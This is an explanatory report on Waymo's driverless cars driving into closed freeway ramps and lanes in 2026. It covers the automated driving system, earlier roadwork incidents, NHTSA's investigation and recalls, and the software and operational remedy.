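# Waymo's driverless cars and freeway work zones in 2026

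## What are Waymo's automated driver and a freeway work zone?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service in US cities using cars with no human driver. In April, May, October and November 2026, these cars repeatedly drove into freeway ramps and lanes that road crews had closed for construction. Waymo filed a safety recall and changed its software in June. On November 11, California barred the driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and filed a second recall over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

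### The automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) consists of the sensors, computers and software that together do all the driving. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver and says passengers don't need to know how to drive. By contrast, the driver assistance that many carmakers sell still requires a person to sit behind the wheel, pay full attention and take over when the car can't handle a situation.

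A car is driverless when nobody sits behind the wheel. Waymo prefers the phrase "fully autonomous" for driving without a human specialist in that seat. The company also sends out cars that drive themselves with a trained employee at the wheel, and it planned to continue testing that way after the California ban, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). During driverless trips, Waymo staff can provide remote assistance by responding to a car's requests for information or suggesting a path, while the ADS keeps driving.

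Every automated driving system (ADS) has an operational domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive the car. Within that domain, its work has four steps.

The first is sensing. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the three-dimensional shape of the car's surroundings. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain and fog. Cameras pick up color and text, and Waymo says they can spot construction zones from hundreds of meters away. Software combines the data from all three into one picture of the scene. When a road is closed, lidar can measure the shape of a line of cones, but the system relies mainly on cameras to read a "ramp closed" sign.

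In the second step, the car matches its sensor data to a detailed map to work out exactly where it is. Waymo makes this map before it opens in a new area, recording lane markers, curbs, stop signs and crosswalks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", meaning a starting expectation that fresh sensor data can correct. The company argues that a good map lets the onboard computer focus on whatever is new, such as a sudden detour. Waymo updates its maps continuously, but if a crew closes a lane with cones at ten in the evening, the map shows the lane as open until an update reaches the car. Until then, the car has to use its sensor data to correct the map.

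The software next predicts what the surrounding road users may do. It usually estimates several possible paths for each, and these depend on the type of road user, since a cyclist and a truck move differently. The planning stage then uses this information to choose a lane, a speed and a steering path.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that handles all four of these steps. It has two input parts. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model, meaning one trained on images and text together, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It handles rare scenes in which what is happening matters more than where objects are. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the slow part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even though the lanes may be clear.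 Both parts feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behavior and generates the car's own path. The full-size models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and installs those.

A separate validation layer, which Waymo calls a "hard backstop", checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo does not explain in either post whether this layer treats a line of cones as a limit, the detail that would matter most for a closed lane.

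Two generations of the Waymo Driver were on the road in 2026. The fifth is fitted to Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs, with 29 cameras on each car. The sixth has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, one fewer lidar than the fifth, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. When Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operations with the sixth generation in February, it said that a new 17-megapixel sensor let it use fewer cameras, and that the lidar works better around highly reflective signs and in road spray on freeways. The sixth generation first appeared on a new vehicle, the Ojai, and Waymo is also fitting it to the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

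The Ojai has new hardware, but in May Waymo (2026) described its technology as an evolution of the existing Driver, so a weakness in one generation's software could plausibly appear in the other. Most of the fleet was still fifth-generation that summer. The June recall covered 3,871 systems of that generation, while AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported about 300 of the new vehicles in commercial service.

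### Where the cars drove on freeways

Waymo offered driverless freeway rides to its employees before the public. In January 2025, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that employees would soon ride in driverless cars on the 10 and the 405, two of the main freeways in Los Angeles. KQED reported in *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* that Waymo had run such trips for employees and their guests for more than a year before the public got access.

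Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides on November 12, 2025. The rides were the first of their kind from any US robotaxi company, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), and ran around the clock, at first for customers who had opted in to new features. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles as the first markets, with Austin and Atlanta to follow.

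A year later, Waymo operated on freeways in five markets: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, CNN, 2026) attributes this list, which does not include Atlanta, to the company. Elsewhere the public service used only surface streets, but Waymo was preparing to expand its freeway driving. In August 2026, for instance, it announced that it would soon start driverless freeway testing in Dallas, which it called the final step before public rides.

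News reports disagree on how many markets Waymo had in all. Aguilar Prieto gave 13, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gave 15. Waymo's announcements support the higher figure. Waymo counted 14 cities at the start of September in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Las Vegas opened later that month. Excluding Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo's *Where you can go* directs customers to Uber, doesn't quite explain the lower figure, because CNN listed Austin as one of five freeway markets within its 13.

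### The parts of a freeway work zone

A work zone is a stretch of road set aside for construction or maintenance. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the national standard for marking one, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) makes whoever has jurisdiction over the road, usually a public agency, responsible for the closure plan and its devices, so a taxi company does not decide where the cones go.

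*616.3 Temporary Traffic Control Elements (MUTCD Chapter 6C)*, from Missouri's transportation department (MoDOT), lists the usual markings of a work zone as signs, barriers, pavement markings, work vehicles and "channelizing devices", which are cones, drums and similar objects that guide traffic. A site may have only some of these, so two work zones that both meet the standard can look quite different.

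Work zones share a layout, which MoDOT illustrates in its *Traffic Control Work Zone Components*. Drivers first reach the advance warning area, where signs warn them of what lies ahead. Iowa's transportation department says drivers need enough time to adjust their driving before they reach the work. The City of San José suggests placing warning signs 1,000 feet apart on freeways and expressways, compared with 200 feet on the slowest city streets. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 1,000 feet in just over ten seconds.

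The transition area comes next and moves traffic out of its normal path. Where a lane is ending, crews set out a taper, a long diagonal line of cones or drums that narrows the lane to nothing so drivers merge into the adjacent lane. Faster roads need much longer tapers. San José's minimum for closing a 12-foot lane is 80 feet at 20 miles per hour and 320 feet at 40, and freeway traffic moves faster than that. A taper that shifts traffic sideways without ending a lane can be half as long.

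The buffer is an empty stretch of the closed lane between the taper and the work itself. *Temporary Traffic Control Zone*, from South Carolina's transportation department, prohibits people, tools, materials and work vehicles there, because the space may give a stray vehicle room to recover. San José's table sets the buffer at 170 feet for a 40-mile-per-hour road. There can also be a buffer to the side, between the moving traffic and the crew. Buffers protect workers, but a vehicle that has slipped through the taper has clear pavement ahead of it for a while, so a system that looks only for obstacles would not detect a problem there.

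The work space comes next and holds the workers, machines and stored material. Traffic passes it in the lanes that remain open. Drivers then return to their normal path in the termination area, the last part of the zone. South Carolina defines this area as extending to the last traffic control device, the last work vehicle or the "End Road Work" sign. San José treats a second taper at this end as optional.

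Three kinds of restriction figure in the events of 2026, and they ask different things of a driver:

| Restriction | What it shuts | How drivers can tell | What a driver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp closure | A freeway entrance or exit | Signs or barriers | Stay off the ramp and find another route |
| Lane closure | One or more lanes, while the others stay open | Usually a line of cones | Merge into an open lane and stay there |
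| Traffic break | Nothing permanently; a police car slows or holds all the traffic behind it | The police car weaves across the lanes | Slow down and stay behind it |

The spring incidents involved ramp closures in the Phoenix area and a lane closure in the Bay Area. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that in November a Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Such a traffic break has no cones or taper and no fixed place on a map, so a driver has to infer the rule from how one vehicle moves.

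An incursion occurs when a vehicle enters a closed ramp, lane or work zone, whether or not it hits anything. Passing a police car during a traffic break is therefore a separate kind of failure, even if the two have a common cause.

### Recalls and permits

Two government agencies had power over these cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US federal agency, oversees vehicle defects and recalls. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and restricts the permits that allow driverless cars on the state's roads.

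In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and commits to correcting it. Waymo usually corrects defects with a software update rather than by sending cars to a dealer. Waymo noted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it owns every car the June recall could have affected, so no outside owners were involved. The defect was in the fifth-generation ADS, not in the Jaguar it was installed in.

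Manufacturers make the decision in most recalls. NHTSA can investigate and, if a company refuses to act, order a recall, but Waymo decided on the June recall itself, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA's reply to Waymo, acknowledged the recall notice, recorded that the update would be free, and reminded the company that it owed eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. The reply did not assess whether the remedy works.

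A company can file a recall before or after its remedy is ready. When Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 over cars that moved off again near stopped school buses, every affected vehicle already had the new software, as the company stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). At the time of the June 2026 recall, the software remedy was still in development, and Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. In another 2026 recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a stopgap, and NHTSA told it to amend the filing because it didn't describe the final remedy. A company can therefore respond to a defect by restricting the operational domain while it works on how the cars drive.

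NHTSA has authority over vehicle defects nationwide, but it does not authorize taxi services on particular roads. California's DMV decides where driverless cars may operate in the state, and it can restrict a permit because of what the cars have done in traffic, without first establishing which part of the software failed. Its November order covers "operating or testing" driverless vehicles on all of the state's freeways, according to a DMV spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo paused its freeway rides voluntarily.

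## Did Waymo's cars have trouble with roadworks before 2026?

Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks from at least 2021. They stalled at cones, drove into work zones and hit roadside equipment, on surface streets and mostly at low speed. The cars involved ran older software than the 2026 fleet, but Waymo and its regulators already knew about these problems when public freeway rides began in November 2025.

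### Traffic cones in Chandler, 2021

In May 2021 Joel Johnson, who films his Waymo rides for YouTube, was riding alone in a driverless van in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The van needed to turn right onto a multi-lane street, but it stopped because cones closed the rightmost lane. Waymo sent a roadside crew, but before the crew arrived the van started again, completed the turn and stopped between lanes, partly blocking the road (Autoblog, 2021). The van drove away from the crew more than once. Farther along it got stuck among more cones, and a Waymo worker caught up, took the wheel and drove Johnson to his destination, according to ABC 17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

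The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that Waymo called this an "unusual situation" and maintained that the taxi had operated safely throughout. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew* reports that the company told Johnson a remote specialist had given the taxi "incorrect guidance".

The blogger Brad Templeton (2021), in *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, argued that the van correctly identified the shape of the road and the position of every cone. As he understood Waymo's explanation, the ADS gave great weight to the remote instruction and failed when its sensors showed that it couldn't follow it. Templeton did not know what the instruction was, so his account is an informed guess. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina,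 was surprised that nobody told the van to stay put until the crew reached it. He saw poor coordination between the van, the remote staff and the people on the ground, according to Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

### San Francisco's complaints, 2022 and 2023

Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in these years, and many of the city's figures combine the two fleets. Some well-publicized incidents involved only Cruise cars. In August 2023, for example, a Cruise car drove into a street-paving site and got stuck in wet concrete, and the city said it would replace the concrete at Cruise's expense (Autoblog, 2023).

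In late May 2022, San Francisco's emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and other city bodies described those calls to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. According to SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), Cruise cars made up the large majority of unplanned stops reported through December 2022. The agency warned that Waymo's low count might only mean its cars had driven fewer driverless miles.

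Waymo's reported incidents then rose from 5 in January 2023 to 10 in February and 34 in March, before falling to 30 in April, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023). Cruise had 19, 19, 59 and 57 in the same months. The reports came from the public, city employees, the press and social media, and they covered every kind of problem, including blocked traffic and bad places to drop off passengers. They therefore can't show how often either company's cars failed at roadworks.

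The same filing described a new kind of incident, in which driverless cars entered marked work zones where city employees were working in and under the street. Others entered crime scenes or areas closed off with caution tape because of downed power lines. SFMTA gave no totals by company for these incidents, but it attributed one to Waymo. On January 13, 2023, a driverless Waymo drove into the middle of a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. According to SFist (2023), a bystander's video shows workers moving cones to help the stopped car, without success.

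Waymo's cars also continued to stall. KCBS Radio's *Driverless car has 'Waymo' to learn after driving into SF construction site* reported that one stopped at a busy intersection during the morning rush and backed up traffic, and that the company blamed construction.

The evidence against Waymo in particular is thinner for emergency scenes. SFMTA recorded that a Waymo blocked a fire truck's path on April 25, 2023. By August, the Fire Department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, but that figure, from City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), covers both companies. A city statement in ABC7 News' *2 Waymo self-driving cars stall at SF Pride Parade street closures* describes a car that drove through closure tape into a closed lane and became tangled in downed power lines. That would be a close precedent for 2026, but the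 incident can't be counted as a Waymo case because the statement doesn't identify the company.

Waymo promoted its ADS as a single, very experienced driver, since every car benefits from the whole fleet's driving. SFMTA's response in the city's filing looks sound in hindsight. The agency argued that the same reasoning should apply to weaknesses, and that one car's mistake could count as 200 if 200 cars had the same software and would make the same mistake. The commission still approved Waymo's citywide paid service on August 10, 2023. When San Francisco asked for a stay of that decision, it pointed out that the commission itself had acknowledged interference with street construction workers.

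### Work-zone incidents from 2023 to 2025

One of Waymo's own crash reports, *Report 30270-6548* (2023), describes a clearer incursion. In October 2023, a driverless Waymo was passing through a work zone in Phoenix and preparing to turn left when it entered a lane under construction. Part of the pavement was missing, and a front wheel dropped off the edge at about 8 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt, but the car needed a tow.

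On the night of April 16, 2024, several empty Waymos were returning to their depot in San Francisco when they came to a road closure near an on-ramp to Highway 101. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the only way around it was the freeway, but Waymo did not yet drive on Bay Area freeways without a human specialist in the car. SFist (2024) reported that six cars blocked traffic and then pulled onto the closed road; The Washington Times counted seven. Waymo told the Daily Caller (2024) that one car had pulled over to "a safe location", out of traffic, in an area blocked by cones. Other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it in.

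Two months later, a Phoenix police officer pulled over a Waymo that had driven into oncoming lanes in a work zone. Waymo told the police that the car had moved over after encountering "inconsistent" construction signs, according to The Verge.

In August 2025 another Waymo in Phoenix damaged a wheel when it drove over missing pavement at 13 miles per hour. The car had reached a parked construction truck with a flashing left arrow and moved to the left of a line of orange pylons. It was following the path marked by the pylons when it hit the hole, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-11500* (2025). If that account is complete, the car took the marked path but failed to detect a drop in the road, which is a different mistake from entering a closed lane.

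There were also minor collisions. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a car turning out of a parking lot touched a temporary sign on a road with no lane markings, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-8809* (2024). Waymo's *Report 30270-8661* (2024) describes contact with a fallen barricade in Tempe, also in Arizona. Waymo's *Report 30270-9285* (2024) describes a collision between an asphalt roller and a stationary Waymo in a San Francisco work zone that was open to traffic.

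These reports probably undercount incursions. Companies file them under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which covers certain crashes. They would not normally file one if a car drove down a closed lane and left without hitting anything. Both Phoenix wheel drops are on file because the car had to be towed.

### The federal investigation, 2024 to 2025

On May 13, 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24016, of Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system (ADS). It began with 22 incidents, of which 17 were crashes and none involved injuries. The agency estimated the fleet at 444 vehicles. Cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and had apparently disobeyed traffic signs and signals. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the agency learned of the crashes from Waymo's mandatory reports and of cars entering work zones from public sources.

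Ten days later the agency added nine more reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists the combined 31 incidents, at least three of which involved roadworks. One was the October 2023 wheel drop in Phoenix, another was the line of cars near the Highway 101 on-ramp, and a third was a Waymo driving on an unpaved area during road work, in footage posted by an observer. The agency noted that several of the crashes involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

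On June 11 NHTSA defined the behaviors under investigation more precisely. One was "unauthorized driving in construction zones and similar areas segregated from normal traffic flow", which the agency classed as a wrong response to traffic control devices. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo for every such incident it knew of since July 2021, with the causes and any software changes. It also asked how Waymo limited the effect of traffic control devices, such as cones, being moved after Waymo had mapped an area. NHTSA sent this request almost two years before the first freeway incursions of 2026.

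NHTSA closed the investigation on July 25, 2025, without further action. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* reports that the agency had by then identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury. Much of the increase from 31 probably reflects the broad request of June 2024 and a larger fleet. Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, put the fleet at more than 1,500 vehicles. Neither article gives a separate number for work zones.

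NHTSA based the closure on its data analysis and on two recalls Waymo had made in the meantime. Asianet Newsable (2025) dates the recalls to June 2024, after a car hit a utility pole, and May 2025, for gates and similar barriers. Neither recall was about driving into work zones, although the agency had asked Waymo about it. The agency may have been satisfied with Waymo's answers on the subject, or it may have found the cases too few or too mild to pursue. According to the list in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo's later recalls before the one in June 2026 concerned stopped school buses and flooded roads.

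### The recall for gates and chains

The May 2025 recall covered 1,212 fifth-generation automated driving systems, all in cars capable of driverless operation. These cars could hit chains, gates and "other gate-like roadway barriers". Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributed the collisions either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded after detecting it. For example, the system might fail to detect a chain, or detect it but wrongly classify it as something the car can drive through. Waymo did not specify how many collisions each fault caused, and it left the form's field for the cause blank.

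There were 16 collisions, none with injuries. NHTSA had cited seven in its May 2024 letter, and Waymo told the agency about nine more during the investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2022 | Earliest of the 16 collisions |
| May 13, 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| November 7, 2024 | Waymo releases the corrected software |
| December 11, 2024 | Latest of the 16 collisions |
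| December 26, 2024 | The whole fleet has the new software |
| May 1, 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| May 12, 2025 | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo wrote that when the investigation began, it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was working on updates. The corrected version took seven weeks to reach every car, and the last collision happened during that rollout. The filing came about six months after the release and four and a half months after the last car received it, so every car had the update before the public could read about the defect. Waymo said it filed to meet its regulatory reporting obligations.

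Waymo said the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but didn't claim to have eliminated them. The filing contains no collision rate from before or after the update and describes the remedy only as new software, so an outsider can't work out how large the reduction was.

### Which failures resemble entering a closed lane

Waymo reported to NHTSA that its cars did not recognize closure signs at the Phoenix ramp closures in April 2026 and drove past them. An earlier failure is similar if the car missed or misjudged signs or cones closing a stretch of road.

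The October 2023 wheel drop in Phoenix is the closest match among the earlier cases, because the car entered a lane that was under construction and kept going until the pavement ran out. The January 2023 trench incident looks similar, except that the car stopped for the hole, which suggests that it could detect a physical hazard after missing or misjudging the boundary of the site. The public accounts of both incidents are short and do not establish how the ADS interpreted the cones and signs.

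The line of cars near Highway 101 also ended up in a coned-off area, but for a different reason. Waymo's explanation implies that the lead car had no legal way forward that it was allowed to drive, so it pulled into the cones to get out of traffic. Better recognition of cones might not have prevented that, since the car's mistake was treating the coned-off area as an acceptable place to stop. The oncoming-lane case in Phoenix is harder to classify, because the car misjudged where it was allowed to drive in a work zone but ended up facing traffic rather than in a closed lane.

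The Chandler failure was nearly the opposite of driving into a work zone. The van stopped at the closed lane and then couldn't find a dependable way past it. Stopping like this is a nuisance and sometimes a danger to other traffic, but it keeps the car away from the road crew. Making an automated driving system less hesitant around cones could reduce these stalls but, if done badly, could also make cars enter work zones more often.

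The gate and chain collisions also involved a different problem. A chain is a thin object across the car's path that the car has to detect and brake for, whereas a "ramp closed" sign may stand beside the path with nothing across the pavement. The November 2024 software might help at a ramp that a crew has shut with a gate, but there is little reason to expect it to help at one closed only by a sign or by cones with gaps wide enough to drive through.

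## How did the cars enter closed freeways in spring 2026, and what did the recall change?

Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway work zones six times in April 2026. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving, filed a recall in June and updated its software. On July 29, it resumed public freeway rides, starting in Phoenix.

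Most of the detail about these incursions comes from Waymo's recall filing 26E035, which has two versions, dated June 17 and July 2. Waymo described the incidents in the same words in both, but in the July version it replaced a general promise of better software and procedures with a list of the changes and their dates.

### Closed ramps in Phoenix

The first incursion was on Saturday, April 11, and five more followed on Sunday, April 19. Waymo reported to NHTSA that its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" and entered "pre-planned" work zones.

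Waymo could in principle have known about a pre-planned closure before any car set out. It could then have prevented each incursion by marking the ramp as closed and routing the car elsewhere. The ADS could also have prevented it by recognizing the sign on arrival. Waymo acknowledged that the ADS failed to recognize the signs. The routing evidently failed too, since the cars were heading for closed ramps, but Waymo didn't explain whether it lacked the closure information or had it and didn't use it.

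Waymo also left out the names of the ramps, the cars' speeds and whether anyone was riding in them. The ramp names would be especially useful for the five incursions on April 19, because incursions at different ramps would point to a general weakness, while five at the same ramp could be a local problem such as a badly placed sign.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, began a series of meetings on April 20. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman criticized the delay after April 11, arguing that a company that puts safety first would have started investigating that day and would have had a quick process for standing the cars down. He acknowledged that Waymo had not disclosed whether it did any of this.

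Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, as San Francisco's transportation agency had warned in 2023. When one car missed a closure sign, there was reason to expect that others would too, and others did eight days later. Engineers may still have looked into the first incursion without calling a committee meeting.

The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. Roads & Bridges reported that the restriction applied to Phoenix. Waymo did not give the dates when the restriction began or ended.

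The word "operational" suggests that Waymo changed how it tracked closures and routed its cars, rather than how the ADS drives. Elsewhere in the filing, Waymo lists operational changes separately from software updates. Koopman gives the example of telling the cars not to drive in mapped work zones. This rule can work well for closures Waymo knows about, but it doesn't help a car recognize a sign.

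### Lanes closed by cones in the Bay Area

The Bay Area incursions happened four weeks later, on Monday, May 18. Seven cars "entered freeway lanes with active construction" by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the open ones. These cars were already on a partly open freeway, whereas the Phoenix cars had taken closed ramps.

This difference affects whether the April measures should have prevented the second group. If those measures only kept cars away from closed ramps, they would not have applied to a freeway with one lane shut and the others open. Koopman treats May 18 as the failure of a quick fix. He argues that temporary operating restrictions are hard to get right because a company can't count on tracking every road hazard in real time. His criticism is strongest if Waymo meant the April measures to cover lane closures in the Bay Area. The filing doesn't settle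 this, because Waymo described the Phoenix work zones as pre-planned but didn't say whether the Bay Area ones were.

On May 19 the committee met again and restricted freeway driving for a second time. The restriction would last until Waymo had identified and dealt with the root causes, a stricter condition than in April. The committee based its decision on "these and other events", so there may have been more incursions than the 13 in the filing, though the other events may be the six in Phoenix. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* put the total at "at least 13". According to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), none of the 13 involved a collision or an injury.

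Waymo confirmed the freeway pause to reporters on Thursday, May 21 (FOX Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Rides on surface streets continued. SFist (2026) listed the affected markets as the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. A day earlier, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and its cars' trouble with flooded roads.

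Waymo mentioned "recent technical learnings" but no incident in its public statement. It also said its cars safely navigate work zones more than 10,000 times each day. The 13 incursions are few compared with that figure, but the comparison is limited because Waymo did not separate freeways from city streets, where it does much of its driving, or count how often a car passed a closed lane it could have entered.

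### A ride on Highway 101

One passenger's account became public before Waymo confirmed the pause. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home to San Francisco's Mission District when their Waymo drove through a freeway work zone with police behind it.

*Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) reports that the ride was on Highway 101. According to Slade, the car reached the work zone about five minutes into the freeway journey. It tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up. Slade remembered signs and lights as well as cones, so the closure seems to have been well marked. A highway patrol car followed, and he heard someone repeatedly shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the work zone and took an exit into a residential area.

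The fast driving lasted around 20 seconds, according to Tangermann's *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police*, which draws on the couple's interview with CBS. After the car pulled over, a Waymo representative came on the line and asked whether the couple wanted to continue, but they got out.

Slade's ride was probably one of the seven Bay Area incursions on May 18, as Koopman says, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has publicly linked it to the filing. Slade's post is dated May 19 and says the ride happened "tonight", which would mean the evening of May 18 if he posted after midnight. A ride on the evening of May 19 is less likely, since KSTE dates the freeway pause to that day. The place and type of closure also fit the May 18 incursions.

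Slade's description of the failed merge also fits one of Waymo's explanations for the seven incursions, that the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car that can't find a gap in traffic may treat the vehicles beside it as the main danger. Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones", while Waymo said its cars drove between them. He may have meant that the car was moving fast, not that it hit the cones.

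Slade's account shows that the car didn't stop for the patrol car inside the work zone, which some headlines described as fleeing the police. The account leaves unclear whether the ADS had detected the patrol car or recognized that it was supposed to stop.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's staff were controlling the car. SFist reported that a remote operator took over before the trouble began, citing a second video from Slade. Slade's words, quoted in BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*, are less definite. He wrote that "a remote operator or something" came on and told the couple to keep their seatbelts on. The car then tried to merge and, when it couldn't, drove through the cones.

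The ADS keeps driving during remote assistance, so a voice in the cabin does not mean that a person was steering. The voice may also have belonged to someone who only talks to passengers. But if Slade remembered the order correctly, someone at Waymo was in contact with the car before it entered the closed lane and may have had a chance to stop it. Wrong guidance from a remote specialist contributed to the 2021 Chandler incident, but there is no public evidence that this happened on Highway 101.

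### The defect and the decision to recall

In the recall filing, Waymo said the defect was that a car "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". The defect therefore includes how the car drives once it is inside the zone. A car that strayed past the cones and then stopped would still be a problem, but it would put workers and other vehicles in less danger than one that continued at freeway speed.

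Waymo gave two possible explanations. The automated driving system could fail to recognize the work zone and treat the closed lane as ordinary road. It could also wrongly prioritize avoiding other freeway hazards, and might then enter a lane despite detecting signs of a closure. Better recognition alone would not fix the second fault, because the car would also need to give the closure more weight when choosing a path.

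Waymo's only explanation for Phoenix was that the cars failed to recognize the signs. For the Bay Area, it joined the two explanations with "and/or" and didn't say how many cars each applied to. All seven cars might have had the same fault, or the faults might have differed between cars.

Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause of the defect blank in both versions, as it had in its 2025 filing on gates and chains. The committee had set the May restriction to last until Waymo identified the root causes. The company may well have found them, but it did not explain in the filing why the ADS failed to recognize the zones or why it ranked the hazards wrongly.

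The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation automated driving systems produced between March 17, 2022 and May 19, 2026, the day of the second restriction. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which makes sense for a fault in shared software. The recall included every vehicle capable of driverless freeway driving and no others. The declared defect therefore concerns only freeways, although cars can also encounter coned-off lanes on city streets.

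The recall did not include any sixth-generation cars. By Waymo's criterion, this implies that those cars could not yet drive on freeways without a human driver, not that the newer system was free of the fault.

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue on June 1 and asked for more information about how the cars performed around work zones. It met again on June 8 and decided to file a recall. NHTSA dates Waymo's report June 12 and acknowledged it on June 17. The Next Web counted the recall as Waymo's sixth.

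Waymo moved faster than it had with gates and chains, when it filed a recall about six months after releasing the corrected software. This time the board made its decision three weeks after the Bay Area incursions. Koopman nevertheless asks why Waymo did not file a recall in April, when it first restricted freeway driving over the problem. He suspects that news coverage influences when Waymo files, but concedes that the timing alone can't prove it. Slade's post and the committee's second meeting came at almost the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the seven incursions.

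### What the remedy changed

As of June 17, the filing described the remedy in one sentence, in which Waymo promised software that would help the cars avoid entering work zones and detect when they were inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". It also promised to update the filing after deploying the remedy.

In the July version of its report to NHTSA, Waymo said it started updating cars on June 16, a day before the date on the earlier version. NHTSA's letter of June 17 still described the remedy as under development, probably because the letter relied on the June 12 report.

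The July version describes six changes. The right-hand column below is an inference from how Waymo worded them.

| Part of the remedy | What Waymo changed | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The software is better at recognizing freeway work zones | Signs, cones or other cues that the sensors can pick up |
| Priority | The software weighs work zones more appropriately against other freeway hazards | The ADS having recognized the work zone |
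| Speed | The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a work zone | The ADS suspecting that it is in one |
| Emergency vehicles | The car responds better to authorized emergency vehicles when it may be in a work zone | The ADS suspecting that it is in one and detecting the emergency vehicle |
| Planned closures | Waymo is better at identifying scheduled work zones and keeping cars out of them | Accurate information before the car arrives |
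| Remote assistance | Staff can do more to help a car that has entered a freeway work zone | Staff learning of the incursion in time |

The first four are software changes, and Waymo classed the last two as operational. The change in how the cars handle planned closures most directly addresses the Phoenix incursions, and it resembles the measures Waymo had already introduced in April. It depends partly on data from road agencies. In Johns's report, Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that agencies doing highway work feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. If a crew starts early or closes a different lane from the one scheduled, the data can be wrong by the time a car arrives.

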